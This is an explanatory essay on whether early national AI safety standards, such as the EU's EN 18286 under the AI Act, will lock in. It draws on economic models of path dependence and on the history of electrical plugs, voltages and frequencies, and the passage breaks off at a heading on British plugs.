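# Path dependence and ratchets in national AI safety standards

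## What national AI safety standards are and why their early form may matter

National AI safety standards are the rules and technical documents a country uses to try to limit harm from AI systems. They range from statutes to manuals written by committees of engineers, and most are very new. The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, dates from July 2024. Legislators amended it in 2026, and it takes full effect only in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

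Countries are mostly developing AI safety standards separately. *Position* (2026), a paper on linking national AI regimes through shared technical standards, contrasts the binding duties of the EU and China with the voluntary guidance that the United States mainly relies on. Electricity began similarly in the 1880s, with voltages and fittings that differed from place to place, and travellers still carry plug adapters. Some people fear that early differences in AI rules will also become too expensive to undo. Others fear that governments will keep adding safety rules and never remove any.

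### Laws, regulations and standards

A law is a text that a legislature passes and courts enforce. A regulation, in most countries, is a more detailed binding rule that a ministry or agency makes under a law. In the EU, however, a "regulation" such as the AI Act is itself a law and applies directly in every member state. A technical standard sets out how to make, test or manage something, but it is not binding on its own.

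The part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* on technical barriers to trade defines a "technical regulation" as a document "with which compliance is mandatory" and a "standard" as one with which it is not. However, the international vocabulary from which the WTO took its terms allows a standard to be either mandatory or voluntary, and ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), a guide from the American national standards body, warns that people often confuse standards with technical regulations. The WTO definitions also leave out services, and much AI reaches customers as a service over the internet, but the distinction between mandatory and voluntary still applies well enough to AI.

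Someone then has to check whether a product complies, a process called conformity assessment. The international standards bodies define it as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) lists its usual forms as testing, inspection, auditing, certification and accreditation. The maker may sometimes do the checking itself, but in other cases an outside body must do it.

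*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that in Europe the law sets the results to achieve, standards give reproducible ways to demonstrate them, and conformity assessment verifies that demonstration. For example, Article 17 of the AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI, such as systems for hiring or law enforcement, to run a quality management system. A European standard, EN 18286, specifies what such a system should contain, including documentation and control over the AI's life cycle. An assessor, or the company itself, then checks the company's practice against the requirements.

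A certificate for a company's management does not certify its products, though the two are easily confused. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can be certified to this standard without having shown that any particular system meets the AI Act.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

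The EU has the most explicit procedure for giving a voluntary document legal force. The European Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that names the legal provisions the standard should support. A committee drafts the standard, and the Commission checks it against the law. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a harmonised standard with full legal effect, and a company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the company does not comply.

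CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first standard in support of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October.

A company may still ignore EN 18286 and prove that it satisfies Article 17 in its own way, but few will want to. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the EU took this method from its product safety rules rather than from its earlier digital laws such as the GDPR, so there is experience to go on. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) quotes their verdict that the presumption of conformity "renders any other means of achieving compliance more costly and time-consuming", and adds that courts already treat harmonised standards as part of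 EU law. The same paper acknowledges that the standards route is also difficult for start-ups, which often lack the expertise and testing facilities to use it.

Buyers and insurers can have the same effect without any new law. A cloud company that wants US federal agencies as customers has to pass FedRAMP, a government programme that checks its security against controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *The 'Old AI'* (Clarke and Cooke, 2022) describes how the New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued rules for electrical installation in 1881, after which insurers charged less to cover buildings that met them.

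A recognised standard can also affect liability, because after an accident a court may use it to judge whether the company took reasonable care. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* tells potential buyers that the standard can "lower liability exposure". BSI, the British national standards body, sells the document, so this is partly a sales pitch, but the reasoning is sound. Regulators can also start using a voluntary text as their benchmark, as *Position* says happened with NIST's cybersecurity framework.

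### Who writes the standards

The two main international standards organisations are the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which dates from 1906, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose catalogue Narayanan and colleagues put at over 24,000 standards. Their members are national bodies such as BSI and ANSI. Europe also has CEN and CENELEC, which set up a joint committee for AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021. CEN and CENELEC members have to follow common rules for giving a European standard national status, according to the cover of the draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). BSI is still a member, so Britain has a national edition of a standard for complying with the EU AI Act even though it has left the EU. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced that edition in July. NIST,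 by contrast, is a US government agency that publishes its own guidance, including a voluntary framework for managing AI risk.

These committees make choices that legislators left open, and outsiders have trouble seeing how they do it. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the EU's AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The committees are also working in a hurry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut in which a draft that does well in its public enquiry can skip the formal vote, with comments held over for the next version. This is a sensible way to meet a deadline, but companies may build their compliance departments around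 a first version whose known faults the committee has put off fixing.

### Fitting together and limiting harm

Some standards, called interface standards, make things fit together, as a file format does. Which option a committee picks often matters less than whether everyone picks the same one. Others are safety standards, which limit harm, for example by setting a minimum thickness for insulation. The level they set matters a great deal, and a country benefits from a good safety standard even if no other country adopts it.

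A plug standard covers both compatibility and safety. The size and spacing of the pins determine whether the plug fits the socket, while the insulation and the earth connection help protect the user from shock. These aims can conflict, because a two-pin plug no longer fits the old sockets once an earth pin is added.

Most AI standards so far are safety standards rather than compatibility standards. EN 18286, for example, covers how a company organises itself and doesn't affect whether other companies' products work. Labels for AI-generated content are closer to compatibility standards, such as those for plugs. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, describes plans for an EU code of practice that would encourage consistent, machine-readable marks on synthetic images, sound and text. The marks are meant to limit deception, but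 they protect people only if detection software can read them, whatever the source of the content.

Different requirements can be cumulative, meaning that one product can meet them all, or contradictory, meaning that no single product can. EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are cumulative. The Commission ordered EN 18286 because it found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the AI Act, but a company can satisfy both standards with a single management system, and BSI offers a mapping between them. Requirements would be contradictory if one country ordered AI companies to delete users' conversations after 30 days and another ordered them to keep the same records for a year. A company active in both countries would then have to run two versions of its product.

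Cumulative requirements can be more expensive to meet than contradictory ones. Countries have incompatible plug standards, but an adapter costs only a few dollars. Having to comply with twenty regimes, each with its own audit and paperwork, could force a small company out of its foreign markets.

### Two separate questions

Two questions follow about the rules that countries are now writing.

1. Will early national differences persist and be incompatible?
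2. Do rules move only towards greater strictness?

The first question has two parts, whether a difference lasts and whether it does damage, because a difference can last for decades and do little damage if the requirements are cumulative. Economists call it lock-in when switching away from an earlier choice costs more than those who would have to switch are willing to pay. The second question is whether there is a regulatory ratchet, named after the tool that turns only one way. A single clear case of loosening refutes the claim that safety rules only tighten, but a few such cases are consistent with the milder claim that governments tighten them easily and loosen them rarely.

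People often run the two worries together, as if rules that are hard to change must also be rules that grow. But either can be true without the other:

| | Rules only tighten | Rules tighten and loosen |
|---|---|---|
| **Incompatible differences persist** | Each country grows stricter along its own lines, and companies face ever longer lists of conflicting duties | Each country adjusts its rules up and down without coming closer to the others |
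| **Differences fade or become compatible** | Countries end up with rules that work together and only get stricter | Countries end up with rules that work together and revise them in either direction |

Electrical rules show that a standard's strictness and its design can change independently. A country can make its wiring code stricter every few years without changing the shape of its sockets. It could also, in principle, switch to a neighbour's plug without tightening its rules on shocks.

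The practical advice differs too. If differences persist but strictness can move both ways, governments should take most care over definitions, formats and test methods at the start, and can guess at how strict to be. If rules converge but only tighten, governments should worry most about early requirements that turn out to be pointless, because everyone will be stuck with them.

### Why compare AI with electricity

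Electricity, like AI, has a huge number of uses, most of them harmless and some deadly. Private companies installed it before there were rules, accidents frightened the public, and governments and insurers responded. The outcome can be traced over more than a century in many countries. At a Harvard conference on AI, the law professor Noah Feldman called electricity "probably the most regulated industry in U.S. history", making the point that regulation had not stopped its growth (Fortune, 2024).

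Other comparisons are available. RAND, the American research organisation, has looked for lessons in nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) examines industrial-era laws such as the US steamboat acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871. Electricity has both an interface standard and a body of safety rules within one technology, so its history can be used to study both questions.

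Clarke and Cooke made a first attempt at the comparison. They spent about two weeks on it and posted the result as a draft. They warned readers that neither of them has a background in history and that Clarke thought the piece more likely than not contained an important error, so it is best read as a source of leads.

Clarke and Cooke conclude that experts have most influence before the rules mature. In 1882 the British Parliament asked a society of telegraph engineers and electricians for rules to prevent fires from electric lighting, and those rules became the foundation of today's UK wiring code. But their account also contains a counterexample to the idea that early choices last. Britain left its electricity supply to uncoordinated local companies until 1926, moved it step by step into public ownership, and privatised it from 1990, so the organisation of the industry changed completely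 twice while the wiring rules kept their original foundation. Clarke and Cooke had also hoped to study how countries tried to standardise plugs, but ran out of time.

The comparison with electrical sockets has one main limit. Sockets stay in walls for decades, and household appliances have plugs to match. AI companies replace their models within months, so a new rule can reach most of the models in use fairly soon. If national AI rules do become hard to change, the cause will have to be something that outlasts the models, such as auditors' training, contract wording or statutory definitions.

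## How an early choice becomes hard to reverse

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur used an imagined island to show that chance can settle an outcome permanently. Cars arrive on the island all at once, before anyone has made a rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers have no preference, but each side becomes safer as more people choose it. They use both sides until one gets ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and then everyone else adopts it. An observer could not have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences, and it need not be the better one. Once everyone uses that side, offering individual drivers a small reward to switch would achieve nothing.

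### Arthur's model of two technologies

Arthur published the finished model as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In it, two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently adopts whichever technology benefits them more at that moment. Half, the R-adopters, naturally prefer A, while the rest, the S-adopters, prefer B. Both technologies improve with use, because experience exposes faults and leads to better versions, so each benefits new adopters more as more people choose it. Economists call this increasing returns.

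| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| **R-adopter** | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| **S-adopter** | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B. For an R-adopter, aR and bR are what each technology is worth when nobody else uses it, and r is how much each earlier adopter adds to that value. aS, bS and s are the same quantities for S-adopters. R-adopters prefer A (aR > bR), and S-adopters prefer B (bS > aS).

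Both types will go against their own preference if the other technology is far enough ahead. Comparing the payoffs in each row gives the two thresholds:

- An R-adopter switches to B when nB − nA is greater than (aR − bR) / r.
- An S-adopter switches to A when nA − nB is greater than (bS − aS) / s.

An adopter will choose the option they like less once its lead in users exceeds the strength of their own preference divided by the value of one more fellow user. The total number of users does not affect this threshold.

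For example, suppose that A is worth 10 to an R-adopter and B is worth 7, while A is worth 2 to an S-adopter and B is worth 9. Each earlier adopter adds 2 points for everyone. R-adopters then switch once B leads by more than 1.5, which in whole people means 2. S-adopters switch once A leads by more than 3.5, which means 4. One possible run goes like this:

| Adopter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
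|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | R | S | R | R | S | R | R | R | S |
| Choice | A | B | A | A | B | A | A | A | A |
| A's lead afterwards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The first eight people follow their own preference. The ninth is an S-adopter, who would get 9 + 2 × 2 = 13 from B but 2 + 2 × 6 = 14 from A, and so takes A. That widens A's lead, and from then on everyone takes A.

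If the same people have the same preferences but the two early S-adopters choose first, B leads by 2 after two choices. The third person, an R-adopter, would get 10 from A and 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 from B, and so chooses B. B then takes the whole market.

A is also the worse result in this example, because with equal numbers of both types its average starting value is 6, while B's is 8. Yet A still has a one in three chance of winning. Between the thresholds, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one at each step, so its chance of winning is the distance from the starting point to B's threshold divided by the distance between the two thresholds, which is 2 / (2 + 4).

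Changing the result is much cheaper early on. When A leads by 4, a subsidy of just over 1 point would bring S-adopters back to B. When A leads by 20, the subsidy would have to exceed 33 points, and R-adopters would need even more.

These results depend on returns continuing to increase. If r and s are zero, everyone follows their own preference and the market splits about evenly. If each technology gets worse as more people use it, adopters drift towards whichever is behind. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. If the benefit of extra users eventually levels off, both technologies can survive.

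### Why users may wait for one another

Adopters in Arthur's model never reconsider their choice. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied what happens when a better standard appears in an industry that already uses another. In their model, all firms switch if each prefers the new standard and knows that the others do too. The first firm to switch can count on the rest to follow, because none wants to be left alone on the old standard.

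Uncertainty about whether others will switch can keep firms on an old standard. Suppose two firms would each gain 3 if both switched to a new one, but a firm that switched alone would lose 6. Each knows that it would gain if both switched, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other would follow. Switching first then has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 6 = −1.5, so both firms wait and miss out on the 3, even though either would have followed the other. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia".

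Two firms can often coordinate a switch by talking, and a standards committee lets a whole industry do the same, but millions of households have no such forum. Switching is also harder when it has to be gradual, because the first to switch have few others to be compatible with and bear most of the burden. The opposite mistake can happen when a few large users switch and strand the rest, who then follow even though they would have preferred everyone to stay.

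### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David introduced to economists in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters jammed if the typist hit their keys in quick succession. The typist couldn't see the printing point, so a jam might produce a string of repeated letters before anyone noticed. Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics moved the R into the top row, which let a salesman type TYPE WRITER using only that row.

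QWERTY's early lead was tiny. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival companies soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, and some of these had an "Ideal" keyboard. Its main row held the ten letters DHIATENSOR, enough to spell over 70% of English words. But by the mid-1890s the industry was moving rapidly to QWERTY, just when the engineering reason for it had disappeared.

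David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was now worth more if typists knew its layout, a condition he calls "technical interrelatedness". There were also economies of scale, because every office that bought a QWERTY machine gave learners a reason to study QWERTY, and every new QWERTY typist made the machines more attractive to offices. Retraining a typist was expensive, which made the investment nearly irreversible, while changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheap. Manufacturers of other keyboards therefore adapted their machines to the typists. Training can evidently keep a standard in place even after the equipment becomes easy to change.

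David also argued that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which had apparently shown that the cost of retraining typists on a keyboard August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s would be recovered within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy's report at an organisation called Dvorak International. *Typing Errors* (1996), their popular article in *Reason*, criticises the report. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak had improved by 75%, while eighteen given more practice on QWERTY had improved by only 28%, but the experimenters had scored the groups differently. They compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, but for the QWERTY typists they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. The averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's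 measured gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later tested the keyboard for the US government's General Services Administration, the experiment was conducted by Dvorak himself, who owned the patent.

In Strong's test in the 1950s, ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to get back to their old QWERTY speeds. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists practising on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that QWERTY had faced real competition. In August 1888 Frank McGurrin, the Remington champion, won a New York contest at 95.8 words a minute. That month Thomas Osborne reached 126 in Toronto on a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard.

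Their case against the Navy study is convincing. Their case that QWERTY is as good as any alternative is weaker, because Strong tested only twenty people, all of whom already knew QWERTY. He found that retraining is expensive, which is one of the reasons David gave for QWERTY's survival. The evidence does undermine the idea that QWERTY causes large losses worldwide. Later ergonomic studies put Dvorak a few percent ahead at most. Anyone can now change a computer's keyboard layout in its settings, but few people do.

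Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory experiments and found none. They concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, as Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports. Their result is some evidence that people can escape a bad standard when switching is easy. But nobody in a laboratory has spent years learning to use the inferior product, so the experiments provide little evidence about standards that depend on training.

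### Harmless, regrettable and avoidable lock-in

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* distinguished three degrees of path dependence that people often confuse.

| Degree | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First: harmless | An early choice had lasting effects, but no available option was better | Someone parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life |
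| Second: regrettable | The choice turned out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known at the time | Buyers choose a video format before anyone knows that its rival will improve |
| Third: avoidable | Someone knew or could have found out, a workable way to do better existed, and people did not take it | Most buyers prefer one format, but each is unaware that the others do and buys the rival |

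Only avoidable lock-in could justify intervention. Correcting harmless lock-in would gain nothing, and in the regrettable case no government could have chosen better with the knowledge available. Even for avoidable lock-in, Liebowitz and Margolis want evidence that a specific policy's benefits would exceed its costs, including the cost of administering it. This is the economist Oliver Williamson's "remediability" test.

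Under this strict test, nothing has gone wrong if getting all the users to move together would cost more than the move is worth, however much everyone dislikes the result. That is a sensible way to decide whether a government should act today, but it doesn't reduce the burden of living with the original choice. A choice that was merely regrettable can also become avoidable if the cost of switching later falls enough to make it worthwhile and everyone stays put anyway. This gives regulators a good reason to review old decisions from time to time, even those that were reasonable at the time.

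Arthur warned that a government has little margin for error when it props up the weaker of two increasing-returns technologies, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one can drive out the leader. He suggested that governments might instead fund the exploration of promising but less popular options. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David replied that the policy implications of path dependence were subtler than critics presumed and usually quite different.

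Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that avoidable lock-in is common, because anyone who knows of a better option can usually make money from it. In the numerical example above, a thousand adopters would get about 2,000 points more from B than from A. A company that owned B could offer the first customers a discount and recover the money from later ones.

The main historical case is the contest between two videotape formats, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, with one-hour tapes. RCA brought VHS to the United States in the summer of 1977 with a four-hour machine. VHS was outselling Betamax there within months, and by more than two to one in mid-1979. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Buyers wanted to record whole films and football games, and expert tests found no consistent difference in picture quality, though people often describe VHS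 as an inferior product that won.

So a standard that buyers judge better can overtake one with a two-year lead. But Betamax had its lead when most households had yet to buy a recorder. Betamax and VHS also had corporate owners with a reason to recruit partners and cut prices. Arthur assumed that nobody owned the competing technologies, which is closer to the situation of public rules. No company owns a country's safety law, so none can subsidize its early adoption and profit from it later as an owner.

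### From technologies to institutions

The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that political institutions are especially prone to increasing returns. He built on Arthur's work on technology, which traces increasing returns to four sources: set-up costs, learning, coordination and adaptive expectations. Each has a counterpart in a national system for auditing AI.

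Set-up costs arise first, when a government founds an agency, accredits laboratories and writes guidance. It would have to pay for much of this again under a different system. Auditors and compliance staff then learn the procedures, getting quicker at them and finding ways around the faults, while any alternative remains untried. Coordination adds to this as insurers, courts and large customers begin to ask for the same certificate, which makes it more useful to hold. Adaptive expectations are the hardest to see. If people believe that a system will last, they train for it and write it into long contracts, which helps it last.

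Markets have some of these features too, but Pierson gives several reasons why politics has more. Political action usually depends on what many other people do. Formal institutions are hard to change, often by design. People in power can use their authority to strengthen their own position. It is often unclear whether a policy is working. A company with a bad product may lose its customers, but Pierson points out that most of politics has nothing like natural selection to remove what works badly. He makes a partial exception for relations between states.

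Some political lock-in is deliberate. Liebowitz and Margolis cite Williamson's observation that the parties to a political bargain may intentionally make it hard to change, so that neither side can easily go back on it. The resulting inflexibility is a drawback the parties accept to secure the deal.

Path dependence can produce a lasting mix instead of a single winner. Pierson illustrates this with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first few draws change the proportions a lot and later ones hardly at all, so the proportions settle, but they could settle almost anywhere, such as 99% red or 60%. By analogy, national rules could settle into a few lasting blocs without any one taking over.

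### Change without replacement

Kathleen Thelen and her co-authors object that this makes institutions sound more rigid than they are. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen argue that slow, piecemeal changes can matter as much as sudden ones. One of their examples is the British House of Lords, which grew out of consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century and had become a hereditary chamber by the early nineteenth. It survived the arrival of democracy, but Parliament removed the Lords' veto over most laws in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958 and expelled most of the hereditary members in 1999.

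The life members of 1958 are an example of layering, in which reformers add new rules without repealing the old ones. Institutions can also change by reinterpretation, when officials or judges put an existing rule to a new use. A rule's effect can even change without anyone acting, as when inflation gradually makes a fixed fine trivial. These ideas have been influential, and Giovanni Capoccia, a political scientist at Oxford, describes a general shift in his field from how institutions shape behaviour to how institutions change.

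The objection is strong for the content of rules, since legislators can amend a statute one clause at a time and a regulator can reinterpret it without amending it at all. It is much weaker for interfaces, because a plug that only partly fits a socket is useless. Gradual change also doesn't necessarily make countries' rules more alike. If each country builds on its own earlier rules, those rules can change a great deal over fifty years and still be just as hard to reconcile.

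### When lock-in is strong

Five conditions make an early choice especially hard to reverse:

1. The installed base is durable. The equipment, skills or contracts that people have built around the standard will be useful for many years, so leaving early wastes them.
2. The standard has complementary parts. Changing one part means changing others, which often belong to somebody else. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, uses the example of railways, for which a track gauge is worth more if a greater number of connecting lines use it.
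3. There are many users and nobody coordinates them. Each then has reason to wait for the others, as in Farrell and Saloner's model.
4. There is no gateway, such as an adapter, that would let people on the old and new standards work together during the change.
5. Replacement is slow and staggered. If everything wore out in the same year, a country could switch quite cheaply even from a durable standard. Usually things wear out one at a time, and each replacement has to fit what is already there.

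The conditions help to explain why typewriters and video recorders turned out so differently:

| Condition | QWERTY in about 1900 | Betamax in 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Durable installed base | Yes: typing skills could last a whole career | Weak: few households had a recorder |
| Complementary parts | Yes: machines, typists and typing schools | Yes: recorders and tapes |
| Many uncoordinated users | Yes: offices and typists chose separately | Partly: a few manufacturers could steer the market |
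| No gateway | Yes: nothing translated a typist's habits to another layout | Yes: the two formats used different cassettes |
| Slow replacement | Yes: typists entered and left the trade one by one | No: most buyers were buying for the first time |

The conditions that make a choice hard to reverse do not all have equal weight, and removing one can sometimes be enough to allow a change. On a Sunday morning in September 1967, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. It had an installed base of roads, signs and buses, millions of drivers with settled habits, and no possible gateway, since cars can't safely use both sides during a transition. But the government could set the same date for every driver, which removed the uncertainty about whether others would switch.

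## How plugs, voltages and wiring came to differ

Sweden could switch sides of the road in one morning because a single government controlled the roads, but nobody had that control over electricity in the 1880s. Each local company built a power station, ran wires to nearby customers and chose equipment to suit its own system. Most households wanted electricity only for lighting, and electricians wired the lamps in permanently, so it hardly mattered whether the next town or country used different equipment.

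### Plugs before standards

Portable appliances arrived before most homes had wall sockets. A 1909 toaster pictured in WorldStandards' *Why isn't there a universal standard electric plug?* has a screw fitting like a light bulb's, so it could draw current from a lamp holder. Some manufacturers designed their own connectors, according to the Museum of Plugs and Sockets' *Appliance connectors*. The SPARK Museum's *The story of the invention of the electrical plug* says that American industry settled on the two-pronged plug more than 20 years after the first home appliances appeared.

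Lamp holders were at first just as varied. In 1892 American lamp makers were using at least fourteen incompatible bases. By 1900 Edison's screw base had about 70% of the market. To make it the standard, campaigners sold adapters at cost to owners of the two main rival sockets. Within a few years the screw was the only base in ordinary American use, though England kept its bayonet fitting. Adapters can evidently help end a split between standards, as well as make it easier to live with, at least when one standard is already well ahead.

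No such campaign brought national plugs together. Americans came to prefer flat blades and most Europeans round pins. The Museum of Plugs and Sockets' *Domestic Plugs and Sockets* attributes the variety to competing local designs and to differences in current and voltage. From the mid-1920s manufacturers added an earth connection to household plugs, but the design varied by country. Britain used a third pin on the plug, Germany put metal clips at the sides, and France had a pin sticking out of the socket. Each design made users safer, but plugs that had been roughly similar now differed more.

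The number of plug types today depends on what one counts. The museum lists 13 standards for domestic plugs and sockets, while WorldStandards counts 15 styles. But the museum estimates that people use at least 60 types in homes and offices, excluding heavy-duty and three-phase plugs. Some of these are deliberately different, for example to keep ordinary appliances off a special supply for medical equipment. The Los Angeles Times (1994) put the number of varieties at 50 worldwide, including 20 in Europe. The counts of 13 and 15 are the better guide to how many national systems a universal plug would have to replace.

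### 110 or 220 volts

Edison's first lighting systems ran at about 110 volts. He had found that higher voltages made his bulbs' light unsteady and shocks more dangerous. But the lower voltage required more copper. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so a 2,200-watt heater draws 20 amps at 110 volts but only 10 amps at 220. The power wasted as heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the 110-volt supply needs wire with four times the cross-sectional area to keep the waste the same.

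This mattered less while customers had only a few lamps. By the time tungsten bulbs were widely available, American companies had built too many 110-volt circuits to want to change, according to CleanTechnica's *Why Do Some Countries Use 120V Power While Others Use 240V?* (2023). Manufacturers therefore made tungsten bulbs for 110 volts. Several European electricity companies began offering 220 volts in the early 1900s, and 110 volts eventually almost disappeared there. Countries that bought their equipment abroad mostly got the voltage their supplier used at home.

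As appliances became more powerful, the United States and Canada also wanted a higher voltage. According to the Museum of Plugs and Sockets, the cost of replacing every appliance deterred them, and they chose a supply that offers both voltages. In this "split-phase" system, two live wires and a neutral enter the house. Each live wire is now at 120 volts relative to the neutral, but they swing in opposite directions, so the voltage between them is 240. A lamp connects to one live wire and the neutral, while an oven can connect to both live wires. Edison had devised a similar three-wire system in the early 1880s to save copper.

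Split-phase supply is a gateway between the two voltages. It gave Americans most of the benefit of a higher voltage without making their lamps and toasters useless. It also removed much of the reason to switch fully. An ordinary American socket still supplies less power than a European one, so an electric kettle takes longer to boil.

Unlike a plug's pins, voltage can also change a little at a time, because most appliances tolerate a small difference. Power companies raised 110 volts to 115 and then 120, and 220 to 230 or 240, while continuing to serve existing equipment. Japan adopted the American 110-volt supply and then lowered it to 100.

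### 50 or 60 hertz

Most power companies moved from Edison's direct current to alternating current, which transformers can raise to a high voltage for long-distance transmission and lower again for the home. Alternating current repeatedly reverses direction, and its frequency in hertz is the number of complete cycles per second. In a generator, this depends on the machine's speed and its number of magnetic poles:

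Frequency = pairs of poles × revolutions per second

Some early frequencies were mostly by-products of the machinery. In 1891 a power station at Lauffen in Germany had generators with 16 pairs of poles turning 2.5 times a second, which gives 40 hertz. The Swiss manufacturer Oerlikon then ran the same type of generator at Hochfelden, near Zurich, at 3.125 turns a second, which gives 50. The Hungarian company Ganz counted reversals of the current per minute and chose a round 5,000, or about 42 hertz, and much of Italy used that frequency for decades.

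Engineers had conflicting reasons to prefer some frequencies to others. The electrical engineer Neidhöfer (2011) explains in *50-Hz frequency* that about 25 hertz suited heavy power uses, lamps needed at least 42 to avoid flicker, and transformers worked best at 60 or more. Emil Kolben, an engineer who had worked on both sides of the Atlantic, advised in 1893–94 that anything from 50 to 60 would do well for most purposes. By that standard, neither 50 nor 60 hertz was a bad choice, and the split between them is close to what Liebowitz and Margolis call harmless path dependence, although the two are incompatible.

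Owen (1997), in *The origins of 60-Hz as a power frequency*, writes that engineers at Westinghouse in Pittsburgh chose 60 hertz in 1891 and engineers at AEG in Berlin chose 50 the same year. Neidhöfer credits Oerlikon with adopting 50 hertz first, in 1890, and points out that AEG was still demonstrating a 40-hertz system in 1891. In either case, a few manufacturers chose the frequencies and their exports spread them. Japan already had American 60-hertz equipment when the Tokyo Electric Light Company installed six AEG generators in 1896. The country still uses 50 hertz north-east of Mount Fuji and 60 to the south-west.

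Within most countries, however, the differences disappeared. In 1914 central London had 41 generating stations running at eight frequencies. This was tolerable while each served its own customers, but stations have to run at the same frequency to share power directly, so those with unusual frequencies were cut off. Heilbronn, the town supplied from Lauffen, kept its 40-hertz system until 1925 but could not expand it into the surrounding 50-hertz market. Geneva's power station ran at 46 hertz, isolated from other systems, until it closed in 1943. The last 50-hertz areas in Southern California changed to 60 hertz in 1948.

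Formal standards came late in this process. By about 1900, 50 hertz was already the usual choice for new power stations in continental Europe. Germany's association of electrical engineers recommended either 25 or 50 hertz in 1902 and only 50 from 1914, then made 50 hertz the full standard in 1930. Berlin and Hamburg each had a single electricity company, which made agreement easier there than in London.

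Inventors and manufacturers then designed equipment around the common frequency. In 1916 the inventor Henry Warren installed a clock in a Boston power station that showed operators whether their current was running at 60 hertz. According to IEEE Spectrum, such clocks helped stations share electricity, and Warren also sold household clocks that kept time by the current. A household clock built for 60 hertz would lose ten minutes every hour on a 50-hertz supply.

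Engineers can build a gateway between countries instead of converting a whole grid. Brazil uses 60 hertz and Paraguay 50, and they own the Itaipu dam on their border in equal shares, so half of its generators run at each frequency. Paraguay does not need most of its half, so the plant converts the surplus to direct current and sends it about 800 km to São Paulo, where other equipment turns it into 60-hertz power. This is expensive, but a few large organisations can plan and pay for it, whereas households with foreign plugs have to deal with each appliance separately.

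### Why changing a plug means changing other things

Replacing the plug on an appliance takes a few minutes, but the appliance also has to match the supply voltage. WorldStandards' *History of domestic electricity* warns that a 120-volt appliance in a European socket will produce sparks and smoke. A simple heater designed for 120 volts would draw twice its intended current at 240 volts and produce four times the heat. Incompatible plugs are sometimes useful because they prevent this mistake.

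The plug also has to suit the wiring behind the socket. A house's fuses or circuit breakers cut off the current before the cables in its walls overheat, but a lamp's flexible cord is much thinner than those cables. A fault could overheat the cord without drawing enough current to blow the circuit's fuse. Countries deal with this in different ways, and Britain's solution depends on its plug.

### Why Britain replaced its plug

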